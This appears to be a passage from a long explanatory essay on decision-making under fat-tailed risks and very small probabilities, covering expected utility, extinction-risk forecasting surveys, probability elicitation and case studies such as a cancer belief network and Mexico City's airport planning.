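The median event size is 1.7 in the first column and 1.9 in the second, a difference that few records would reveal, but the average is two and a half times as high in the second. When α is 1.1, more than a quarter of the average comes from the largest one in a million events.

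Suppose a researcher has records of 100 disasters whose sizes follow a Pareto distribution exactly, and estimates α at 1.2. The typical error in that estimate is about 0.12, so the 95 percent range runs from 0.96 to 1.44. The average size of a disaster is 3.3 times the minimum if α is 1.44, and infinite if α is 0.96.

Averaging the recorded sizes directly doesn't avoid the problem. With ordinary data, halving the typical error in an average takes four times as many observations. When α is 1.3 it takes about 20 times as many, and when α is 1.1, about 2,000 times. Pasquale Cirillo, in his section of *Forecasting* (2020), therefore calls quantities with an α of 1 or less "trivially not predictable". He also cites the statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb's rule of thumb of treating anything with an α up to 2.5 as unpredictable in practice.

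In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) criticize single-number forecasts of such variables, using COVID-19 as their example. Epidemics grow by multiplication, so a small error in the growth rate can become a huge error in the death toll. They argue that policy should be based on the disease's statistical properties and the risks these create, instead of a best guess.

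They were responding to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two co-authors, who had argued that forecasts of the pandemic had failed. Ioannidis and his co-authors also prefer full distributions to single numbers, but they object to considering extreme outcomes only for the disease, because lockdowns and other precautions can have extreme consequences too. The objection is serious for anyone using expected utility, which requires probabilities for the harms of both the disease and the precautions.

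Another reply is that real disasters have a maximum size, since a pandemic can't kill more people than there are. The average is then finite, but it still depends on events that nobody has observed. With an α of 1.1, the average is 6.0 times the minimum if the maximum is 1,000 times the minimum, and 8.5 times the minimum if the maximum is a million times the minimum.

### When expected utility is infinite

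With some common utility functions, expected utility has no finite value. Economists often assume *constant relative risk aversion*, which means a person's attitude to gambling a given share of her wealth does not depend on how rich she is. One such function is u(c) = −1/c, where c is her consumption as a fraction of its present level. Her utility is −1 now and −2 if her consumption halves, and it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

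Suppose her consumption will drop to a half with probability 1/2, to a quarter with probability 1/4, to an eighth with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possibility contributes −1 to her expected utility (1/2 × −2, 1/4 × −4, 1/8 × −8), so the sum has no finite value. Now suppose the first ten probabilities stay the same, but each later one is a third of the one before it, instead of half, and the remaining probability goes to no loss. Her expected utility becomes about −12. The two cases differ only in events with a total probability below one in a thousand.

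*A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (Geweke, 2001) shows how easily expected utility can become infinite in standard economic models. If the logarithm of consumption follows a normal distribution with a known spread, expected utility is finite. An analyst who has to estimate the spread from data should instead use a Student's t distribution. The two distributions can look almost identical in the middle, but the tails of the Student's t are fat enough to make expected utility under u(c) = −1/c infinitely negative.

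The axioms don't prevent this, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, as stated earlier, covers lotteries over a finite list of outcomes, and here there are infinitely many.

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman applied the idea to climate change in what he called the dismal theorem. Scientists have too little data to rule out extreme warming, so their probability distribution for warming has a fat tail. If utility also falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss is infinite. The most extreme possibilities then outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis, including the choice of discount rate.

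*An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) accepts that Weitzman made an important point about how analysts choose distributions, but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. The infinite loss requires both a fat tail and unlimited exposure to it. The required utility function is also hard to accept, because it implies that society should give up nearly all its consumption to remove any chance, however small, of losing everything. Yet people accept small risks of death for small gains, as when they cross a street for a $10 bill.

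Setting a floor on utility removes the infinity, but the advice may then depend on where the analyst sets the floor. In the first version of the example above, a floor at about a thousandth of present consumption gives an expected utility of −11, and a floor at about a millionth gives −21. No data could show which floor is right. Nordhaus therefore has a good answer to the claim that the loss must be infinite, but a weaker form of Weitzman's concern remains, because assumptions about unobserved extremes can still determine the result.

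### When the calculation may be wrong

Scientists sometimes calculate the probability of a disaster from theory, without waiting for records. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a calculation gives only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

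P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the reported risk of a disaster is one in a billion. If the argument behind that figure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster would be one in a thousand if it were, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the reported figure.

"Probing the Improbable" suggests that an error rate of one in a thousand is not unusually high for scientific work. It cites a statistical model implying that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Experts also make mistakes when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

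Some people feared that a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert the whole Earth into matter like themselves. Physicists used the behaviour of cosmic rays to put the risk below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent. To keep the second term of the formula below two in a billion, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below about one in 1.5 million. If that chance were one in a thousand, the risk would be three in a million per year. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, that is about 19,500 expected deaths a year instead of at most 13.

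Researchers found a flaw in the collider's safety case after it had been running for five years. Part of the case relied on the Earth's long survival under cosmic rays, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005 and still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

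An even smaller calculated probability wouldn't settle how large the risk is. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. With a probability that small, the first term of the formula contributes essentially nothing, and the whole risk depends on how likely the reasoning is to be wrong and what would follow if it were.

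One objection is that a mistake in the calculation could just as well mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues answer that when the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel.

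The chance of disaster if the argument fails is harder to estimate, and they admit there is very little to go on. If it is one in a thousand, the report's one in a billion becomes one in a million. If it is one in a billion, the report's figure doesn't change. The formula shows that the calculated number can be far too low, but someone still has to supply the missing probability by judgment.

### Working around the missing data

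*Extreme value theory* lets researchers estimate how likely events larger than any on record are. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, which includes the Pareto. An engineer with a century of river levels can fit such a curve to the highest floods and extend it to estimate the size of a flood expected once in 10,000 years. Any error in the estimated tail carries over to this estimate. With the 100 disasters described earlier, the size that one event in 10,000 exceeds could be anything from about 600 to 14,000 times the minimum. The method also assumes that the future resembles the past, which is doubtful for rivers in a changing climate.

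A *fault tree* breaks a disaster down into failures common enough to measure. Suppose a hospital loses power only if the grid, a generator and a battery all fail at once, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being out of action. If the failures are independent, the chance of a blackout is one in a billion, and 3,000 trials of each part without a failure would be enough to support the one-in-a-thousand figures. But if there is a one-in-100,000 chance of a flood that disables all three, the true risk is about 10,000 times the calculated one. An analyst can also overestimate the risk by entering a rule-of-three bound for every part. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism.

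Near misses and minor accidents provide more data than disasters do, but using them to estimate the risk of disaster requires knowing how often a minor event becomes a major one. Waymo's record shows that this ratio can change. Its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, so an analyst who assumed the usual share of serious crashes would have predicted 82 percent fewer of those too. The actual reduction was 95 percent, so the analyst would have predicted more than three times as many serious crashes as occurred. The ratio is very uncertain, because there were only about three such crashes. The analyst's assumption would have made Waymo's cars look too dangerous, but the same assumption would make a system that prevented minor crashes and caused unusual fatal ones look too safe.

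Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a theory correctly predicts smaller disasters, having other people repeat the calculations, and looking for independent arguments that reach the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The main safety study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used this approach. Its first argument was that any black holes should evaporate at once. Its second was that if stable ones were dangerous, cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. But arguments by people with the same training may share a mistaken assumption, so Ord and colleagues also propose a "red team" to argue that the disaster could happen.

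## How people answer when asked for very small probabilities

When neither records nor theory can supply the probability of a disaster, people have to estimate it by judgment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest tournament yet on threats to humanity's survival. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast the risks from nuclear war, pandemics, artificial intelligence and other sources, explained their reasoning and tried to change one another's minds. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few succeeded, even though there were bonuses for persuading others.

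The institute also asked 912 college graduates some of the questions. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, between the superforecasters' 1 percent and the experts' 6 percent. The researchers then asked the same group again in a different format. They first showed people about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to give the chance of extinction as "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million.

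| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Graduates, asked for a percentage | Graduates, shown examples and asked for "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' first answer for extinction from any cause is 750,000 times their second.

The two versions differ in both the examples and the response format, so the survey can't show which difference caused the drop. Anchoring on the examples is a plausible cause, because the new medians are close to the odds of becoming president. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes a further test in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). When the researchers removed the least likely examples, they found that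 several people were choosing the lowest number on offer. These people may have been badly calibrated, or they may have meant only that the risk was very low.

The percentages could be just as misleading. Karger suspects that people who give a low percentage often don't distinguish 2 percent from 1 in 300,000. He recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15 percent.

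Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, reports that in the same survey the graduates' median forecast for the year of human extinction was 2500. If the annual risk were constant, an even chance of extinction by 2500 would imply a chance of about 11 percent by 2100, which is roughly twice the graduates' first answer and 1.6 million times their second. This comparison is rough, because the risk could be much lower in this century than in later ones, and some people may have just imagined a disaster and guessed its date. The graduates' median forecast for the number of people yet to be born also casts doubt on their answers. It was 9 billion, which would take only about 70 years to reach at the current rate of about 130 million births a year.

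When Karger was interviewed in September 2024, the institute hadn't yet tried the second version on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still matter. Dividing the experts' 6 percent by 750 instead of 750,000 would give about 1 in 12,500.

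### Scales and comparison risks

Experiments with everyday hazards come closer to distinguishing between the two explanations. A *risk ladder* lists familiar dangers in order of likelihood so that people can compare a new risk with them. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three studies in which people estimated the likelihood of rare hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The choice of scale strongly affected the estimates. Showing people a ladder or a set of comparison risks didn't reduce this effect or make their estimates more consistent with their own ratings of the same risks on other scales.

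Comparison risks tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, with less change for more common ones. Both the comparison risks and the "1 in X" format may therefore have contributed to the drop in the graduates' answers. The effect of comparison risks on accuracy is easier to assess for everyday hazards than for extinction, because researchers can look up how often everyday hazards kill people but have no such figure for extinction.

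People also have trouble interpreting small probabilities that someone else gives them. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how risky a chemical plant was when its chance of causing a death was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. People who saw only one of these figures gave similar ratings whichever it was, despite the hundredfold range. People needed fairly detailed comparisons with familiar risks, such as car accidents, to tell the plants apart. Such comparisons may therefore help people understand a small probability, even if they don't make people's own estimates consistent across scales.

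How risky something seems also depends on whether its probability is given as a yearly chance or as a number of years. A flood with a 1 percent chance of happening each year, for example, is also called a "100-year flood". *The Effects of "Time" and "Probability" Formats on Risk Perception and Decision‐Making* (2026) compared these two formats for typhoons, health care, dangerous jobs and investments. When the probability was extremely low, people saw less risk in the format with years and were less inclined to protect themselves. At somewhat higher probabilities the effect reversed, and it faded as the probability approached 50 percent. Officials who want people to take hazards seriously therefore can't rely on one format for all of them.

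The same study found that for very unlikely events, describing the risk in years made the differences between options look larger and led more people to choose the safer option. Suppose one dam is expected to fail once in 10,000 years and another once in 100,000 years. The 90,000-year gap looks huge, but the annual probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 percent both look close to zero.

How the question describes the event can also change the answer. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in 1994 that breaking an event into parts usually raises its judged probability, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, found that it can also lower it. When a question listed a few unusual examples followed by "any other", people judged the whole category less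 likely than when the question gave no examples. They apparently thought about the unusual examples and neglected the more likely ones covered by "any other". A survey that mentions asteroids and volcanoes before asking about extinction from any cause might get a lower answer for the same reason.

### Avalanche users and forecasters

Professional experience with a hazard doesn't necessarily solve these problems. European avalanche services rate the danger in a region on a five-point scale from "low" to "very high". The chance that a person crossing a slope will trigger an avalanche is supposed to rise sharply from each level to the next, by a roughly constant factor. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked users of the Scottish forecasts to estimate that chance at each level. About 320 people answered,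 most with more than five years of experience in winter sports.

| Danger level | Median estimate | Increase from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | |
| Moderate | 22% | 4.4 times |
| Considerable | 50% | 2.3 times |
| High | 70% | 1.4 times |
| Very high | 90% | 1.3 times |

The average estimates rose in almost a straight line. Ebert and colleagues also applied a looser test, which required only that each step be larger than the one before, and about 11 percent of users passed. Both users and the professional forecasters who write the warnings tended to overestimate the chance of triggering an avalanche and underestimate how much riskier each level was than the last.

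The researchers randomly assigned users to give a percentage, a number of slopes out of 100 or a number of days out of 100. The format made a significant difference at the lowest danger level. There was weaker evidence of a difference at the second-lowest level and no such difference at the three higher levels. This suggests that the wording of a question matters most when the probability is small.

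The slider accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 100, so nobody could enter a chance of 1 in 1,000. This may have raised the estimates for low danger, but it can't fully explain the straight line, because people could have answered 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81. A more likely reason for the forecasters' errors is a lack of feedback. Unlike a weather forecaster, an avalanche forecaster rarely learns what would have happened if someone had crossed a slope that everybody avoided.

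### What a thousandfold difference does to an expected loss

Such errors would hardly matter for the surgery patient. An extra complication that kills one patient in 100,000 lowers the expected utility of surgery by at most 0.00001, while the expected utilities of surgery and the drug differ by 0.03. Making the complication a thousand times rarer would therefore change almost nothing.

A thousandfold error in a probability changes the expected loss by a factor of a thousand, which matters far more when the outcome is enormous. In the table, a disaster kills all 8 billion people alive, and each death counts as a loss of $10 million, a round figure for illustration.

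| Probability of the disaster | Expected deaths | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million | $4,000 trillion |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | $800 billion |
| 1 in 15 million | 533 | $5.3 billion |
| 0.000001% | 80 | $800 million |

A $10 billion programme to eliminate the risk is an obvious bargain if its probability is 0.001 percent and a waste of money if it is 0.000001 percent. The graduates' two answers also lead to opposite decisions about the programme.

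*Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris, with the institute, 2023) discusses a response to this problem from some advocates of the precautionary principle. They argue that if forecasters can't reliably tell 0.001 percent from 0.000001 percent, governments should treat a forecast of 0.000001 percent as if it were 0.001 percent. In a reply to Morris, Stan Pinsent objected that this would raise forecasts that are mostly too high already. He argued that people rarely think about events as unlikely as one in 100 million, so someone whose real view is 0.000001 percent is much more likely to say 0.001 percent than the reverse.

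Pinsent may be right about people who answer in percentages. But the graduates' second answers show that a different question can produce extremely low numbers. If the graduates were picking the smallest figure they saw, their answers could easily have been too low. Morris describes both errors, saying that people usually ignore very unlikely events altogether but give them too much weight when asked about them.

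### Scoring the tournament

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 tournament questions had known answers. On these short-run questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. The sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about as well as someone at the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. That is a reason to distrust the public's percentages, but the experts' short-run accuracy doesn't show that their similar percentages for extinction are right.

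Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that predicts no change does well on those questions, even though it doesn't distinguish a 1 percent chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of long-run risk were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about extinction. Morris also notes that the two groups often agreed about the short-run questions while disagreeing strongly about extinction. If both groups expect the same thing by 2030, the outcome won't show who is right about 2100.

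The groups did differ on progress in AI. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. These results are evidence that superforecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. They are much weaker evidence about whether capable AI would kill everyone, which is a separate step in the argument.

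Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The researchers think this pattern fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. But these participants may also sincerely believe that most of the danger lies further ahead.

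A later project by the institute gives some support to the second explanation. In a mix of debate and joint study, 22 people spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent, and discussion barely narrowed the gap. But for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave 40 percent and the sceptics gave 30 percent, so much of their disagreement was about timing. The sceptics' two answers are still hard to compare. At a constant rate, 0.1 percent by 2100 would grow to only about 1.3 percent in 1,000 years, so they must have expected the risk to rise steeply, given much of their 30 percent to outcomes short of extinction, or answered differently because the period was longer.

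More recent forecasts are still in percentages. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 0.08 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if it progressed slowly, and 1 percent if it progressed rapidly. Experts are evidently willing to give probabilities well below 1 percent. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) put a similar question to four leading AI models, whose median was 6 percent by 2050, compared with 2 percent for the experts. An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026, but strong results on questions that researchers can score don't remove the doubt about tiny probabilities, whether they come from AI models or people.

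### Looking for a better question

Researchers can test response formats on rare events whose frequencies they know. Karger demonstrated this during his interview by asking Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed below one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably more dangerous and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of around 1 in 50,000. The comparison raised her estimate, whereas people shown examples in the public survey gave much lower estimates, so comparisons don't always lower answers. But one person's improvement doesn't show that comparisons make answers more accurate on average.

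Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment along these lines in 2024. Among the first few hundred participants, some formats were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, but Karger didn't yet know whether the result would hold. The institute also planned to have skilled forecasters estimate the chances of rare events in simulated worlds, where the researchers set the true probabilities, and to check whether their answers contradicted one another.

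Pinsent suggested asking in stages. A forecaster would first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and then narrow the range. The interviewer could also point out what the answers imply. Someone who puts extinction from all biological causes at 1 percent and extinction from natural pandemics at 0.8 percent is attributing four fifths of the biological risk to nature, and may want to revise one of the numbers once she sees this.

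A format that works well for questions about stings and lightning might still fail for questions about extinction. Rodriguez knew something about how often people are stung and how common allergies are, and Karger could check her answer against death records. A forecaster asked about an unprecedented disaster has no such frequency to recall, so a better format can help her express her opinion but doesn't give her better grounds for it.

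## Records of applied decision analysis

The surgery patient's decision needs only two probabilities and two utilities, but organizations that work with decision analysts often need many more. A few of their projects have good records of how many numbers they needed, who supplied them and how long it took.

### Four thousand probabilities for one disease

Around 2000, the Netherlands Cancer Institute treated about 80 people a year for cancer of the oesophagus. Doctors chose the treatment using a standard protocol that considered only a few factors. Three quarters of the patients responded well, and the rest had complications of varying severity. Two of the institute's physicians helped computer scientists build a belief network to fit the treatment more closely to the patient. *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002) describes the network.

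The network had more than 70 variables. It needed over 4,000 probabilities because each variable requires a separate set for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. The result of one ultrasound examination required 80 probabilities.

The researchers first looked for these numbers in published studies, but the studies often gave the reverse of the probability the network needed. For example, they gave the share of patients with this cancer who smoke (70 percent), when the network needed the chance that a smoker develops the cancer. The disease was also too rare in the Netherlands for hospital records to supply the missing numbers. The researchers therefore had to rely on the two physicians, who had almost no experience of expressing their knowledge as probabilities.

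The team spent more than a year, on and off, trying standard elicitation methods without success. When the physicians marked their answers on a line labelled 0, 50 and 100, they felt they had very little to go by, and when they put several answers on one line, they tended to space the marks attractively. Mathematical notation for conditional probabilities confused them through several interviews. They also struggled to imagine 100 similar patients. Gambles took too long, and the physicians found many of them hard to imagine because the situations were rare or unethical.

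The method that finally worked described each case in a sentence or two and asked how likely a particular finding was. A vertical scale beside the question was marked with words and numbers: (almost) certain at 100, probable at 85, expected at 75, fifty-fifty at 50, uncertain at 25, improbable at 15 and (almost) impossible at 0. The physicians discussed each case and marked the scale together. They laid related questions side by side, answered the easy ones first and divided the remaining probability among the others.

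In five interviews of about two hours each, the experts supplied the 900 probabilities for the part of the network that diagnoses how far the cancer has spread. Van der Gaag and colleagues report a rate of 150 to 175 probabilities an hour, or one every 20 to 25 seconds. The average over all ten hours was nearer 90 an hour, presumably because explanation and discussion took up the rest of the time.

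The researchers also spent about ten hours preparing for each interview and two to five hours processing the answers. If one researcher did all this and attended the interviews, the work totaled 90 to 105 hours, including the physicians' time, or six to seven minutes per probability. At the same pace, all 4,000 probabilities would take one person ten to twelve working weeks.

These figures exclude the design of the network. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, an earlier account by van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, reports that the design took about two years, with a two-hour interview every two or three weeks. The 2002 paper reports only 11 interviews, of two to four hours each.

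The physicians didn't have to judge all 900 probabilities separately. The definitions of the cancer's stages fixed 144 of them at 0 or 1. Another 241 came from a shortcut that emerged during the interviews. After giving the probabilities for one kind of tumour, the physicians would say, for example, that patients with another kind were 10 percent worse off. The researchers took this to mean that 10 percent of the patients at each depth of invasion would instead have a tumour one level deeper, and calculated the new probabilities accordingly.

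### How good the physicians' numbers were

The printed scale seems to have influenced the answers. Leaving out 0 and 100, a fifth of the probabilities the physicians gave directly fell exactly on one of the scale's five other numbers. The words on the scale caused less trouble than they might have, because the numbers beside them let the physicians show what they meant. The physicians used "improbable" for chances of 5 percent or less, since oncologists avoid telling patients that anything is impossible.

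The physicians' answers for 368 of the probabilities could be checked against the records of 156 earlier patients. For 68 percent of these, the answer fell within the 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the records. Perfect answers would have done so about 95 percent of the time, and the intervals were wide, at 25 percentage points on average. This suggests that many of the answers were quite inaccurate, but some of the records were faulty. The records also dated from 1978 to 1985, so practice may have changed since then.

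When the researchers entered each patient's symptoms and test results, the network identified the recorded stage of the cancer in only 51 percent of cases. They then corrected errors in the records, entered facts they had left out and added three diagnostic tests to the network. Accuracy rose to 85 percent, although they had not asked the physicians to revise their original probabilities. In this project, mistakes in the data and gaps in the model apparently reduced accuracy more than rough probabilities did.

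The 85 percent figure is probably too favourable, because the researchers used the same patients to find the problems and to test the improved network. It also covers only diagnosis. Choosing a treatment would require utilities for survival, complications and being able to swallow. The evaluation didn't test whether the network chose better treatments than the protocol.

### An airport for Mexico City

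In the summer of 1971, Mexico's Ministry of Public Works was preparing to advise the president on how to develop the capital's airports for the rest of the century. The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked on the problem with Richard de Neufville of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Airport Development for Mexico City* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993) reports that the three consultants spent a total of 50 working days on it, not counting the time of the ministry's own staff.

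The options differed in which kinds of aircraft (domestic, international, military and so on) would use which airport. Keeney and Sicherman (1975), in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives*, list six attributes on which the analysts compared them:

- total cost
- capacity, in aircraft operations per hour
- travel time to and from the airport
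- people killed or seriously injured per accident
- people displaced by construction
- people exposed to high levels of noise

Capacity had separate values for 1975, 1985 and 1995, which made eight quantities. The analysts needed a utility function for each quantity, six weights to combine the attributes and three more to combine the years. They also needed a probability distribution for each quantity under each option, which at nine points per distribution comes to 72 numbers per option.

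The formula for combining the attributes was

1 + K·u = (1 + K·k₁·u₁) × (1 + K·k₂·u₂) × … × (1 + K·k₆·u₆)

As in the earlier formula for pain and mobility, each u on the right is the utility of one attribute and each k is that attribute's weight. The weights determine K, because the overall utility u must equal 1 when every attribute is at its best level.

The utilities came from one person, Mexico's Director of Airports. To find the weight for travel time, for example, the analysts used a standard gamble. The sure option was an airport with the best possible travel time and the worst possible result on every other attribute. The gamble led to an airport with either the best possible result on every attribute or the worst possible result on every attribute.

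Keeney and Sicherman admit that such questions are very hard. The director had to imagine combinations of extremes that no real plan would produce, and consider changes in all six attributes at once. Analysts asked about extremes because the answers produced equations simple enough to solve by hand, not because the theory required it.

Keeney and Sicherman's computer program could calculate weights from answers to easier questions about two attributes at a time. Suppose the director is indifferent between improving travel time from its worst level to its best and cutting the cost from its worst level to one with a utility of 0.60. The weight for travel time is then 0.60 times the weight for cost. In 1971, the analysts had used such questions only to check the director's other answers.

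A single official's answers determined how many residents it was acceptable to displace to give everyone else a shorter drive to the airport. Easier questions would still have left that tradeoff to his preferences.

### What became of the advice

The analysts built another model to examine how the government should proceed with the project. It considered less tangible matters, such as political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change course. Keeney (1975) writes in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* that the work had a major effect on the ministry's recommendations, but it isn't clear how much it influenced the final decision.

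Sandford Borins, who knew Raiffa at Harvard and wrote his dissertation on airport planning, later compared Raiffa's advice with what happened. The ministry had wanted to close the existing airport and build a new one at Zumpango, about 40 kilometres to the north. Raiffa recommended improving the old airport before making such a large and irreversible commitment. The government expropriated land at Zumpango in 1974 anyway, but local opposition prevented construction, and the expropriation ended in 2001. The old airport grew to handle nearly 40 million passengers a year.

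When the old airport filled up, the government chose another site, Texcoco, for a replacement. The next government abandoned that plan. An airport opened to civilian flights at Zumpango in 2022, according to Wikipedia's *Felipe Ángeles International Airport*, but it operates alongside the old one.

Borins considers Raiffa's advice prescient, and the old airport's growth supports him. The analysts had also advised against what their client wanted, so they weren't simply justifying a decision the ministry had already made. But residents, not the analysis, stopped the new airport in the 1970s. We also can't tell from this history whether the utilities mattered, since an experienced planner might have recommended caution without asking the director about gambles.

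### Who supplied the utilities elsewhere

Keeney's survey describes several other projects in which analysts measured preferences over more than one attribute:

| Decision | Attributes | Whose preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Landing an aircraft safely | 3 | 20 US Air Force pilots |
| Stocking a hospital blood bank | 2 | The nurse who ordered the blood |
| Dividing a school budget | 4 | 9 school officials and committee members |
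| Sending fire engines in New York | 5 | One deputy fire chief |
| Treating cleft lip and palate | 4 | 89 clinicians and 30 parents |
| Siting nuclear plants in New England | 4 | People familiar with each of four interest groups |

Analysts kept the burden manageable by limiting most of these projects to a small number of attributes and, in some, by putting all the questions to one person.

The survey can't show how often analysts measure utilities, because Keeney chose projects in which they had done so, and he notes that his cases aren't representative. At least four of the projects he covers, including the airport, were his own. Four drew on doctoral dissertations, and a paying client might not share a doctoral student's reasons for spending months on elicitation. The airport is the only case in which he reports that the analysis affected a public body's advice.

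### One risk tolerance for a whole company

Businesses can often make decisions without measuring utilities. If a company cares only about money and the sums are small compared with its resources, an analyst can choose the option with the highest expected monetary value. Ronald Howard, who named the field of decision analysis, wrote in *Decision Analysis* (1988) that attitudes to risk were a real practical concern in only 5 to 10 percent of business analyses.

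For the remaining cases, Howard's shortcut was to describe the company's attitude to risk with a single number, its risk tolerance R, and to use it for every decision. The utility of gaining x dollars is then

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/R)

A company's risk tolerance, R, is roughly the largest sum for which it would accept an even chance of winning R or losing half of R. Executives can also estimate R without answering that question, by using Howard's rules of thumb. Across three large companies, risk tolerance averaged 6.4 percent of annual sales, 1.24 times net income and 15.7 percent of equity.

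A company with sales of $1 billion would therefore have a risk tolerance of $64 million. Suppose it is considering a project with an even chance of gaining $5 million or losing $2 million. The expected value is $1.5 million, and under the formula the project is equivalent to receiving $1.4 million for certain, so the company could safely ignore its attitude to risk. If both sums are ten times as large, the expected value is $15 million, but the project is worth only about $6 million.

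The rules can conflict. If the same company earns only $20 million a year, the net income rule gives it a risk tolerance of about $25 million. The larger project is then worth about minus $4 million, which implies rejecting it, although another rule implies accepting it. Averages from three companies are weak evidence for choosing between the rules.

Asking the executives directly may yield no risk tolerance at all. Someone who counts losses 2.25 times as much as gains, the ratio Tversky and Kahneman estimated, would refuse an even chance of winning R or losing half of R, however small R was. Howard's rules avoid this problem by using the company's accounts instead of its executives' feelings about losses, but analysts must then assume that the resulting number represents what the company wants.

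### Why decision makers resist

Few organizations use even the simpler tools of decision analysis. Riabacke (2012), in *A Prescriptive Approach to Eliciting Decision Information*, found that businesses and public bodies seldom use decision analysis software, though many people believe in its potential. Managers tend to rely on experience, intuition and rules of thumb, and few have training in formal methods.

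Riabacke puts part of the blame on the tools, which calculate well once they have the numbers but often leave users to work out how to obtain them. She and her colleagues ran three empirical studies of elicitation, including a comparison of precise and imprecise answers in Sweden and Brazil. Because people had problems with precise values, she concluded that it would be more realistic to accept imprecise ones, perhaps especially for preferences. Her thesis proposes a method that accepts imprecise values, so she had an interest in this conclusion, but it agrees with the wide ranges that laboratory participants reported when researchers let them.

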